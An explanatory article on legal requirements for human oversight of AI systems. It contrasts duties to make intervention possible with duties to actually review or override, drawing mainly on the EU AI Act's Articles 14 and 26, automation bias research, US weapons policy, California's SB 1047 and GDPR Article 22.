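# Human control over AI systems: requiring the ability to intervene and requiring its use

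## What is the difference between being able to intervene and having to?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people watch an AI system at work and correct or stop it when it errs. Lawmakers have made it a standard safeguard for software that affects people's income, health or liberty, most prominently in the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. A law on oversight can require conditions that enable people to step in, such as a screen that shows the grounds for a result, a button that halts the system, and a member of staff with the authority to press it. It can also require somebody to actually read a file, make a decision or stop a process. An organisation can comply with the first kind of requirement for years without anybody overruling the system.

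### A benefits office

Suppose a city office buys software to score applications for unemployment benefit. The software estimates whether each applicant qualifies, for how long and for what amount, and then recommends that the office grant or refuse the benefit. The European Commission gives this type of system as an example of high-risk AI, the class with the AI Act's strictest product requirements. The system is high-risk even though a human case handler receives the recommendation and could decide differently.

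The company that develops the software and sells it under its own name is the provider. The office, which uses the software under its own authority for professional purposes, is the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the Act's definitions of both terms. An office that commissions its own scoring system and puts it into service under its own name is also a provider and takes on the provider's duties as well.

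An overseer is a person whose job is to watch the system and correct or stop it when needed, here a case handler or a team leader. An overseer overrides an output by disregarding, changing or reversing it, for example by granting a benefit that the software recommended refusing. The means of intervening vary with the setting. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, suggest that a factory robot might need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants it may be enough that staff can disregard the ranking and report problems to the provider.

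Overseers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output of an automated system. It is the only bias the AI Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe it is the first cognitive bias named in EU law. They find the Act's definition simplified, since it covers "automatically relying or over-relying" on an output, whereas psychologists define the bias as trust that the facts do not justify. A case handler who reads the file and then follows a sound recommendation is not biased in the psychologists' sense.

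The errors come in two forms, which *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* traces to research on automation from the 1990s. A handler commits an error of commission by signing a wrongful refusal because the software recommended it, and an error of omission by overlooking a false income figure because the software did not flag it. The effect can be large even among experts. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The AI product was simulated, so the figures measure how people respond to supposed machine advice and do not predict error rates in a clinic.

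### Gates and switches

Writers on AI often use the phrases human "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) instead classifies people's roles by how they causally affect decisions. A person is a gate if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is a switch if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override one, or alter the process itself.

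A benefits office might require a case handler to sign every refusal before it is posted. Or it might let its software send the letters overnight and allow a team leader to hold or reverse any of them. The case handler has to act before a refusal can go out, while the team leader can intervene but doesn't have to. If the case handler falls ill, letters pile up and applicants wait, whereas if the team leader falls ill, every letter goes out, including the wrong ones.

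An older engineering scale ranks automation by degrees of machine authority. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, while at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. The two levels are only one step apart on the scale, but Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between them, from gate to switch. They also stress that the human's role depends on which decision is being considered. An office might require a signature on refusals but let grants go out automatically, which makes the same handler a gate for refusals and at most a switch for grants.

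A switch's effect depends on when it is used. A team leader who holds back a letter before it takes effect changes the outcome for that applicant. An auditor who reviews last month's decisions and has the scoring threshold changed helps only future applicants. A manager can also act beforehand, by barring the software from refusing anyone with dependent children and revising that rule as results come in. Baum and Laux call these synchronous, asynchronous and anticipatory switches, respectively. Of the three people, only the team leader can correct a particular decision before it takes effect.

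Being able to intervene, or having to, does not by itself make someone an overseer in Baum and Laux's sense. An overseer must be systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the system consciously and to intervene in ways that substantially reduce its risks. A handler who must click "approve" on every file, and does so without judgment, is a gate because nothing is issued without the click, but is not an overseer. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study in which tutors reviewed an AI system's answers to students, likewise assumes that a gate provides no oversight when people pass it as routine.

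Baum and Laux go further and say that oversight is always a switch role. This is harder to accept in an office where only the signing handler ever sees the file, because a handler who reads each case and declines to sign the bad ones prevents errors as surely as a team leader does. They reply that such a handler fills two conflicting roles, since someone who has to keep the queue moving is badly placed to judge the process from outside. They suggest adding an independent overseer who looks at patterns across many cases, or designing the system to alert the handler to disagreements with independent benchmarks. The worry about conflict is sound and is a reason to support the handler, but a law need not deny that the handler oversees.

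Goldenfein (2026), in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making), classifies the human roles that laws require by how work is organised: "final decision-maker", "system operator" and "supply chain input". The final decision-maker looks much like a gate and the system operator much like a switch. But Goldenfein focuses on how each arrangement distributes labour, accountability and liability, which the human's causal position alone does not determine.

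### Four kinds of duty

The terms "gate" and "switch" describe a person's position relative to the AI system, but not what the law requires anyone to do. The legal duties fall into four kinds.

A capability duty requires someone to make intervention possible through design, information or controls. In the example, it falls mainly on the software company, which must enable the handler to reverse a recommendation and see the income data behind the score. Article 14 of the AI Act imposes a duty of this kind. An inspector can check much of the company's compliance before the first application arrives. The company breaches the duty if the button to hold a letter does not work, but not if the button works and nobody presses it.

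Article 26(2) of the Act requires the office, as deployer, to appoint overseers with competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this division of duties between provider and deployer fits the causes of automation bias badly. The Act makes the provider responsible for enabling overseers to stay aware of the bias, yet the bias occurs at the deployer's premises, and motivation and organisation contribute to it along with design. Although the software company can put a warning on the screen, it cannot decide how many files each handler gets in a day.

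An exercise duty obliges someone to review, decide or intervene, either in every case or when a stated condition arises. The law might require the handler to read every file before a refusal, or only the files of applicants who complain. It might require the team leader to suspend the software once errors in a monthly sample pass a limit. A duty to review doesn't include a duty to override, so a handler who reads the file and agrees with the score has complied. An exercise duty can also affect how a system is classified. One of the European Commission's examples is a tool that summarises medical reports for decisions on healthcare benefits. It is not classed as high-risk, partly because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. If handlers stopped reading the reports, the exemption would lose part of its basis.

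A result duty obliges someone to show that oversight reduces errors or harm to a stated degree. The office might have to prove a catch rate of 80%, meaning that its overseers detect and correct 80% of the system's errors. If the software wrongly recommends refusal for 50 applicants in 1,000 and handlers correct 40 of these errors, the office meets the target. But if the handlers also turn 60 correct recommendations into wrong decisions, the office ends up with 70 errors, where the software alone would have made 50. A sensible result duty therefore also has to count the overseers' own mistakes.

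In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight partly by its results and assess its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Their most demanding standard also covers risks that the human intervention introduces. Setting a target figure is difficult because, as Baum and Laux point out, there is no ground truth for "safe enough". A benefits office is better placed than most deployers, because entitlement rules often give a right answer that a careful second review can establish, while an employer ranking job applicants seldom has such an answer.

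A law can impose both duties or only one, and some of these arrangements are poor. If handlers are ordered to review every score but cannot see the data behind it, they are answerable for errors they cannot find. Gaube and colleagues call this an illusion of control, in which people carry the responsibility without the agency to prevent harm.

### Functional and performative oversight

Whatever the law requires, the resulting oversight may not work. Oversight is functional if the overseer could and would change a wrong outcome, and performative if it looks like control but would not change a wrong outcome. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for much the same failure, in which humans still appear to be in control but the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgment.

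Sterz and colleagues identify four conditions that an effective overseer must meet. Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects, and epistemic access is knowing enough to see the risk and what would avert it. Self-control is the ability to choose an action and carry it through, which exhaustion or a very dull job can prevent. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. Roughly, an overseer with causal power and epistemic access could change a wrong outcome, but whether they would depends on their self-control and intentions.

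The definition depends on what would happen to a wrong output, so it does not require frequent overrides. A team leader who watches closely but never steps in, because the scores have been right, is exercising functional oversight. Baum and Laux likewise say that in such a case the overseer does not change the decision that goes out but would have resisted a defective one. The office's records may look identical whether or not oversight is functional. Kasneci and Kasneci observe that when reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, the cause may be a good model or a ceremonial review.

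As the benefits office example shows, both the ability to intervene and its use can be real or nominal. A legal duty to use a power therefore doesn't make that power real, and performative and functional oversight don't correspond to capability and exercise duties, respectively.

| | Use is real | Use is nominal |
|---|---|---|
| **Ability is real** | A handler with the full file, enough time and authority reads each proposed refusal and reverses the wrong ones. | A stop button works, and the team leader has authority to press it, but nobody watches the screen. |
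| **Ability is nominal** | A handler studies every file and records objections, but the payment system ignores them. | Clerks must sign every refusal. They see only the score, have no power to refuse, and read nothing. |

Only the handler in the top left cell provides functional oversight. The diligent handler whose objections have no effect has what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", like a stop button that malfunctions. More diligence would not fix that, just as a better stop button would not help an office where nobody watches.

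The office with the unwatched button may fully satisfy a capability duty, and the office with the signing clerks satisfies, at least on paper, an exercise duty that covers every case, but oversight in both is performative. A team leader who is not required to review anything may still watch the screen out of professional habit and stop a bad batch, which is functional oversight without an exercise duty. A mandatory step in military targeting has shown the same weakness as the clerks' signatures. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), drawing on Human Rights Watch among others, describes officers who approved the outputs of AI-assisted targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds. They mainly confirmed a demographic characteristic, without examining or understanding how the system had classified the person.

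The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that legislation can guarantee that a person has the power to intervene, but not that they can still tell when they should. A requirement to intervene has the same limit, because it also depends on the person recognising a wrong score.

Lawyers use "functional" in another sense, for a rule that states what a thing must achieve or enable and leaves open how. The Scottish Government describes its building standards as "expanded functional standards", which set out functions such as resisting the spread of fire. Norway's petroleum safety regulator, PSA (2019), calls its rules "performance (functional) requirements" and leaves companies free to choose solutions. *What characterises the regulations*, published by the regulator under its current name, Havtil, adds that a company that departs from a recommended solution must document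 that its own meets the requirement at least as well. A rule that the scoring software "must allow staff to halt a decision" is functional in this drafting sense. The office can comply with it by providing a button that nobody watches, and its oversight would still be performative.

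## What does the EU AI Act require of those who build AI systems and those who use them?

The AI Act's main rules on overseeing high-risk systems are in Article 14, which covers how a provider builds the system, and Article 26, which covers how a deployer uses it. Neither article imposes a general duty to review every output or to overrule a wrong one, although the Act does require people to act in a few narrower situations. Lawyers disagree about whether a deployer must implement the oversight measures that the provider identifies for it.

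### What providers must build

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the article as of 27 July 2026, after amendments to the Act, and marks no change in its wording. Under paragraph 1, a provider must design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it during use. In the benefits office, a case handler or team leader must therefore be able to oversee the scoring software, but the paragraph doesn't require anyone to make sure that they actually oversee it.

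Article 14 does not define "effectively". Laux and Ruschemeier treat effectiveness as the standard by which authorities should judge compliance. If the software company adds a warning about over-reliance, they argue, it must also assess whether the warning makes case handlers more aware of the problem, since otherwise the requirement would be meaningless. That brings Article 14 close to a result duty, but a result duty must state how effective the oversight has to be, and Article 14 does not. A regulator could fault the company for never testing its warning on case handlers, but it could not find that the handlers had fallen short of a required catch rate. Technical standards may fill in some of the details.

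Under Article 14(2), the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that persist after a provider has met the other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality and accuracy. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) contrasts this with data protection law, where human oversight typically serves human dignity. Dignity might entitle an applicant to a person's attention even if the software never made a mistake, but under Article 14 the case for oversight depends on the harm it can avert. Article 14(2) also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a software company can easily foresee that busy handlers will approve recommendations without opening the files.

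Under paragraph 3, the provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, for instance by hiding the score until the handler has opened the applicant's income records. It can also identify measures suitable for the deployer to implement, such as a limit on files per handler. The provider may use either type or both, as long as the measures are commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. It could therefore rely entirely on built-in measures and leave the office nothing to set up.

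Paragraph 4 is the most specific part of the article. The provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers are "enabled" to do five things:

- Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and address anomalies. A handler might need to know that the software is unreliable for people with several part-time jobs.
- Remain aware of automation bias, above all when the system gives information or recommendations to a human decision-maker, as the benefits software does.
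- Interpret the output correctly. A score of 0.7 is of little use to a handler who cannot tell whether it is a probability of entitlement or a rank among applicants.
- Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in the system's operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. In the office, a safe state might mean that unsent letters wait while existing payments continue.

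All five duties concern what overseers must be able to do, and each is qualified by the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate". The list mainly covers two of the four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues identified. Understanding the system and interpreting its output give overseers epistemic access, and the powers to override and stop it give them causal power. Awareness of automation bias helps somewhat with the third condition, self-control. The list doesn't address the fourth, whether the overseer wants to reduce the risk, which probably depends more on the employer than on the software.

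### What deployers must do

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to follow the system's instructions for use. The instructions are the provider's information on, in particular, the system's intended purpose and proper use. According to the website RGPD's *Article 13* page, they must contain "concise, complete, correct and clear information" that deployers can understand.

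Article 26(1) is hard to place among the four kinds of duty because its content comes from the system's instructions. If the instructions require the office to give every handler two days of training, the duty concerns staffing. If they require a handler to read the applicant's file before any refusal, the office has an exercise duty. A software company, rather than the legislature, wrote that duty, and Article 26(1) makes it binding on the office.

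Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It sets no minimum number of overseers or time per case. An office that has one well-trained team leader overseeing 40,000 files a month has assigned an overseer, and a regulator who objected would have to argue that the team leader lacked "necessary support".

Paragraph 3 lets the deployer decide how to arrange its own staff and work "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures" that the provider has specified. It also leaves other duties under EU and national law in place, so the office cannot cite the AI Act to justify skipping a review that benefits law requires.

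Under paragraph 5, the deployer must monitor the system's operation on the basis of the instructions and, where relevant, inform the provider. If the deployer has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may make it a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and notify the provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority, without undue delay. This is a conditional exercise duty. The team leader in the previous section may choose whether to hold back a batch of letters, but must stop using the software once the condition is met.

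The condition concerns the system as a whole, so a single wrong refusal will rarely meet it, but a run of wrong refusals for applicants with disabilities probably would. It also refers to use that follows the instructions. An office that ignores the manual and gets bad results has breached paragraph 1, but on a literal reading it has no duty to suspend use unless proper use would be risky too.

The monitoring duty is easier for banks and other financial institutions, which fulfil it by complying with the governance rules in financial services law. All deployers must keep the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months. After a wrong decision, the logs may show how quickly handlers approved the software's recommendations.

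| Provision | Who must comply | What it requires | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(1), (3) and (4) | Provider | Build the system, and specify measures, so that people can understand, override and stop it | Capability |
| Article 14(5) | Provider, through its measures; deployer, in acting on a match | Two people verify a biometric identification before anyone acts on it | Exercise, in every case |
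| Article 26(1) | Deployer | Follow the instructions for use | Depends on the instructions |
| Article 26(2) | Deployer | Assign competent, trained, authorised and supported overseers | Staffing |
| Article 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor the system; suspend its use when a risk appears | Exercise, with suspension conditional |
| Article 26(10) | Police and other investigators | Seek authorisation for certain biometric searches; stop if the authority refuses | Exercise, in every covered case |

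None of these provisions is a result duty. Article 14(2) comes nearest, but it only says what oversight must aim at.

### Where the Act orders people to act

The Act's clearest requirements concern remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act or decide on the basis of a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Each person must verify the match themselves, so countersigning a colleague's finding is not enough.

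The Act imposes the double check on the deployer indirectly. Article 14(5) requires the oversight measures under paragraph 3 to ensure the check, and the provider builds or identifies those measures. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius described how, under the 2021 draft, even this duty to use human control would be carried out through the system's design and instructions. The provider would design the system so that two people could sign off a match and the system could log their identities, and the instructions would tell the user that both signatures were compulsory.

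EU or national lawmakers can waive the double check for systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A mistaken match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so this large exception applies where an error may harm the person most.

Article 26(10) partly makes up for this in criminal investigations. It covers "post-remote" identification, which works on recorded material such as security camera footage instead of a live feed. When investigators use such a system in a targeted search for a person suspected or convicted of an offence, they must request authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a judge or an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to judicial review. If the authority refuses, they must stop the search immediately and delete the personal data linked to it. They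 need no authorisation when they use the system to find out for the first time who a possible suspect is, as long as they rely on objective, verifiable facts that relate directly to the crime.

Here the law requires a decision from someone outside the organisation that runs the system. The judge decides whether the police may use the software in a given case, but does not check whether the match is right. Under the same paragraph of the Act, law enforcement authorities may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the system's output. They must therefore find further grounds, although the Act doesn't say how strong these must be. Investigators must also document each use in the police file and submit annual reports to the supervisory authorities. Member states may adopt stricter laws.

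### Must a deployer implement the provider's measures?

Most deployers never run a biometric search, so the Act's practical effect on them depends on their day-to-day duties under Article 26. Suppose that, under the instructions for the benefits software, a handler should process no more than 40 files a day and a team leader must re-examine a random sample every month. The office appoints trained handlers and gives them authority to reverse any score, but ignores both instructions. Has it broken the Act?

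In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude that the Act requires providers to design for oversight and tell deployers how to carry it out, but does not require deployers to implement those measures in practice. They find this odd, because deployers are closest to what the system does in the world. In their reading of Article 26, the only explicit oversight duty for deployers is to assign competent people. They argue that the general duty to follow the instructions "does not clearly extend to establishing complex oversight mechanisms", and they read the monitoring duty as passive observation, combined with suspension once a risk arises. The paper is mainly about how badly the Act fits AI agents, systems that pursue complex goals with little supervision, but this reading of Article 26 applies to all high-risk systems.

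The contrary reading relies on Article 26(1), which requires the office to take measures to ensure that it follows the instructions. Under Article 13(3)(d), those instructions must include the oversight measures under Article 14, so on this reading the office has to follow the oversight measures too. Article 26(1) also applies "pursuant to paragraphs 3 and 6", and paragraph 3 is about implementing the provider's oversight measures. That cross-reference would be strange if the duty to follow instructions did not cover oversight.

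Paragraph 3 also supports this reading, though it is not enough on its own. It preserves a freedom and does not impose a duty, so a defender of Gardhouse and colleagues could fairly say that it merely assumes the measures will be implemented. But the stated purpose of that freedom is to implement the measures. The office may choose which handlers work on which days and how the team leader draws the sample. It is hard to see how the office could treat a freedom to organise implementation as permission not to implement.

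Article 27 obliges public bodies and some private deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before first use. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the assessment must include the human oversight measures "implemented in accordance with instructions for use". This requirement also presupposes that deployers implement such measures, since a benefits office that had implemented none would have a gap in its assessment.

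The contrary reading is better, and the office in the example has probably breached Article 26(1). Gardhouse and colleagues write only that the duty to follow instructions does not "clearly" extend to complex mechanisms, which is more cautious than their conclusion. Their doubt is still reasonable in borderline cases, because the office need only take "appropriate" measures, and a manual may present the monthly sample as good practice instead of a condition of use. No court has settled the point, since the duties do not apply yet. VDE, a German engineering association, expected the Commission to publish guidelines on some deployer obligations in 2026.

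Even on the stricter reading, the manual determines how much oversight the office must carry out. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out this weakness in the 2021 proposal: a provider willing to take regulatory risks could write instructions that did not mandate rigorous oversight, and a user who followed them would not be liable. The final Act also requires such a user to appoint competent overseers. Providers have a commercial reason to require little oversight, because a city comparing two products will notice if one needs twice as many handlers. The main check is the provider's own duty under Article 14, which a system with a seriously inadequate manual might not meet.

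Implementing a measure also differs from using it. If the manual calls for a stop button on the team leader's screen and a named person with authority to press it, the office implements the measure by installing the button and appointing the person. Nobody has to press the button until the instructions or the suspension rule in Article 26(5) require it.

### What the drafts show

The best evidence for Gardhouse and colleagues' argument is the Act's drafting history, though they do not rely on it. Early drafts call deployers "users", meaning the organisations that use a system, not the people it affects.

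A leaked draft dated January 2021 was stricter on both providers and users than the proposal that followed. According to Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, it required providers to specify organisational measures and users to follow them. One measure was to ensure that overseers could decide not to use the system or its output "without any reason to fear negative consequences". A case handler who reverses many scores may well worry about their next appraisal, and no later text addressed that worry as directly.

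The Commission's official proposal of April 2021 replaced this with the user's "discretion" in organising its resources to implement the provider's measures. It mentioned overseers' competence, training and authority only in its explanatory recitals. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius called the change a volte-face. They concluded that the proposal placed no direct oversight obligation on users, who only had to follow the manual. They thought the manual did, however, impose some liability on users, which fits the contrary reading of today's Article 26(1).

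Parliament's amendments of 14 June 2023 would have added a paragraph on human oversight to the deployer's duties (European Parliament, 2024, Amendment 401). To the extent that deployers exercised control over a high-risk system, they would have had to "implement human oversight according to the requirements laid down in this Regulation" and ensure that overseers were competent, properly qualified and trained, and had the necessary resources. Pingen (2023) summarised the clause the same way and noted that Parliament would next negotiate the text with the Council and the Commission.

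The explicit requirement to implement oversight was dropped in those negotiations. The part on competent people was kept in Article 26(2), with "authority" added and "resources" changed to "support". Parliament's phrase about technical and organisational measures was also kept and is now in Article 26(1). The final text also replaces "discretion" with "freedom".

The negotiators deleted Parliament's clause but kept the narrower duty to follow the instructions, which had been in the Commission's proposal from the start. The deletion therefore does not show that the legislature decided to leave deployers with nothing to implement. Parliament's clause was wider because it referred to the requirements of the regulation itself, so a deployer might have had to make up for weak instructions by adding measures of its own.

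The final Act also dropped a duty to intervene. The Commission's proposal and Parliament's amended version both required the deployer to "interrupt the use" of a system after identifying a serious incident. The final Article 26(5) requires the deployer to immediately inform the provider and then others, but includes no separate duty to interrupt. A serious incident will usually also give the deployer reason to see a risk, which triggers the duty to suspend use. But the deployer must now judge whether there is such a risk, whereas the earlier texts required interruption regardless.

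Article 14 changed less. The Commission wanted overseers to "fully understand" the system, Parliament preferred "sufficiently", and the final text uses "properly". Parliament added the requirement that a stopped system come to rest in a safe state. It also proposed an exception to the stop button where human interference would increase the risks or harm performance, but the final text does not include it. The exception in Article 14(5) for policing and borders is in neither the Commission's proposal nor Parliament's amendments, so it must have been added later.

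A smaller edit moved the article further towards system design. The Commission's draft required the oversight measures, including those the user was to implement, to enable overseers to do their work. Parliament instead required the provider to supply the system in a way that enables them to do it, and the final Act keeps that structure. The provider must therefore meet this requirement by the time it delivers the system.

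### Duties and causes of automation bias

Delivery is an awkward moment at which to deal with automation bias, because the bias appears later, in the handlers' daily work. Laux and Ruschemeier trace the Act's focus on providers to European product safety law, which looks first to whoever makes the product. The psychological research they review suggests several causes, most of them outside the provider's control:

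| Suspected cause | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| Interface and presentation of information | Provider |
| Content of the instructions | Provider |
| Training of overseers | Mainly deployer |
| Workload and working environment | Deployer |
| Accountability for decisions | Mainly deployer |
| Tiredness and conscientiousness | The overseer, with some influence from the deployer |

Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will treat the duty as mere notification. The provider would add a line about over-reliance to the manual, the office would file the manual, and the handlers would work as before. A provider might also warn too much. If the software casts doubt on every score, handlers will probably follow it less, but some of them will start reversing correct recommendations. The provider would look diligent, but the office and the applicants would bear the consequences of those mistakes.

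Their remedy is to read the two articles together. Article 26(2) does not mention automation bias, but it requires "necessary" competence, training and support. They argue that Article 14 should help determine what is necessary. A deployer would then have to make its overseers aware of the bias to the extent that the deployer controls the causes. They present this as a plausible interpretation, without claiming that the wording compels it. The interpretation seems sound for training, which Article 26(2) names. It is harder to extend to workload, because a lighter caseload may reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it, and Article 14(4)(b) mentions only awareness.

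If deployers have to implement the provider's measures, the mismatch is somewhat smaller than it first appears. The software company can write a limit of 40 files a day into the instructions, and Article 26(1) then obliges the office to respect it. But the company would then be deciding how a public authority staffs its work, probably with little knowledge of the office and with a financial interest in the sale. An office that knows its handlers are overloaded has better information than the company and less excuse for failing to act.

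The European Parliament had proposed stronger wording here too. Amendment 334 would have required that overseers be "specifically made aware of the risk of automation or confirmation bias". Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Overseers would have had to be told about both biases, whereas the final Act requires only that they be enabled to remain aware of automation bias.

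Article 6(3) exempts certain systems in otherwise high-risk fields from the high-risk category, including some that are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The provider itself decides before launch whether its system qualifies. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can undermine the human review on which the exemption rests, while the exemption removes the duty to address that bias. They suggest requiring providers to check for this bias before claiming the exemption.

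### Fines, new dates and a softer literacy duty

Article 99(4), reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows fines for breaching these duties of up to €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. A software company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. These limits apply to providers' obligations under Article 16, which include compliance with Article 14, and to deployers' obligations under Article 26. Each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies such as the benefits office.

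The dispute over implementation therefore affects when an employer can be fined. If Article 26(1) covers the provider's oversight measures, an employer that ignores them risks a fine even when its overseers are fully trained. But the Act provides no fine for a handler's failure to notice a wrong score, as long as the deployer has met its own duties on staffing, instructions and monitoring.

These duties do not apply yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before they were due to start in August 2026. The regulation was published on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) and entered into force three days later. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* page, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the fields listed in Annex III, such as public benefits, hiring and policing,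 and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as those for medical devices and machinery. Gardhouse and colleagues name the late arrival of technical standards as a key reason for the delay.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Omnibus "more cosmetic than real" and thinks it mainly bought time. Raposo objects that the Act overregulates high-risk systems, but someone who wanted stricter oversight could make much the same criticism of the Omnibus, since it left Article 14 unchanged.

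The Omnibus changed the duty on AI literacy in Article 4, which covers AI systems generally, not only high-risk ones. Providers and deployers must still take measures to support AI literacy among their staff and others acting on their behalf. They do not have to ensure that each person reaches a set standard, as AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains.

This does not lower the standard for overseers of high-risk systems, because Article 26(2) separately requires them to have the necessary competence and training. However, that requirement will not apply to the benefits office until December 2027. Until then, the Act requires the office to support its handlers' understanding of AI under Article 4, but not to put a competent person in charge of overseeing the scores.

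## How do other laws divide the ability to intervene from the duty to review?

The AI Act mainly requires providers to build in a way to override a system, and usually lets deployers decide when to use it. American weapons policy divides responsibility in much the same way. European data protection law, the EU's rules on platform work and some US state laws instead require a person to act in particular cases. The UK and California have since defined what counts as real human involvement, and California's definition depends heavily on what the person can do.

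### Weapons and models that people must be able to stop

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and reissued as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This is a capability duty, which a weapon meets if its controls, displays and procedures let a commander exercise that judgment, whether or not the commander does so in a particular case.

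The directive's definitions closely fit the distinction between gates and switches. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets that an operator has selected, so the operator is a gate. An "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself, but the operator can end the engagement, so the operator is a switch. The directive also allows autonomous weapons that nobody supervises in this way, if they pass a special review. It has no general rule that a human must approve each target.

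The directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to do so "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war. That could require an operator to check a crowded street before launching, but the directive doesn't specify any check. The armed services must also certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate judgment, which is a duty about staffing. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. This approval applies to the type of weapon rather than to each use, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it in urgent cases.

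Under one design rule, if a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. It does this automatically, under conditions its designers set in advance.

The directive's requirement depends mostly on the word "appropriate", which it does not define. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the 2023 reissue left the phrase unchanged and that it had been central to the American position in talks at the United Nations. The vagueness can be defended because the time available to decide varies. A ship's crew under attack from dozens of missiles has seconds to respond, and requiring a person to approve each interception could sink the ship, whereas a drone crew watching a building may have hours. But the vagueness also makes a breach hard to prove, because a commander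 who exercised very little judgment can argue that very little was appropriate.

The directive is also limited to the Defense Department, as *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, notes. It does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or police and border agencies.

The next annual defence bill could turn part of this policy into a duty to exercise judgment. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the bill in June 2026. The directive requires that the weapon allow human judgment, but according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment".

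However, the draft explains "appropriate levels" mostly by listing features of the system. Weapons would have to permit supervision by operators, include ways to intervene or terminate, offer a fail-safe return to manual control, supply enough monitoring data and keep records of how they selected targets. The draft describes this equipment in detail but includes little about what personnel must do with it, so it would be of limited help in establishing whether they had exercised judgment. It is firmer on nuclear weapons, and would bar autonomous systems and AI from any decision to launch or detonate them. The draft was a committee text, and it binds nobody unless Congress enacts it.

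California's legislature tried to require only the ability to intervene in the largest AI models. Its bill SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer would have had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant being able to stop training and stop running every copy under its control. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have needed a similar capability for their customers' models.

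The bill did not say when anyone had to use the switch. Developers would have described the conditions for a shutdown in their own safety protocols, much as a provider under the AI Act writes the instructions its customers must follow. A separate clause would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and might have forced them to withdraw a product. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53, the frontier model law he signed a year later, has no shutdown clause.

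### Article 22 and the human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is the best-known European rule on human decisions and is older than the AI Act. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as a refusal of unemployment benefit clearly does. Baum and Laux observe that many lawyers read the article as requiring a human in the loop, that is, a gate.

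An organisation may still fully automate a decision if it is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, put their point of view and contest the result. Article 22 therefore normally requires human review of every significant decision, but in those two cases requires it only when somebody asks.

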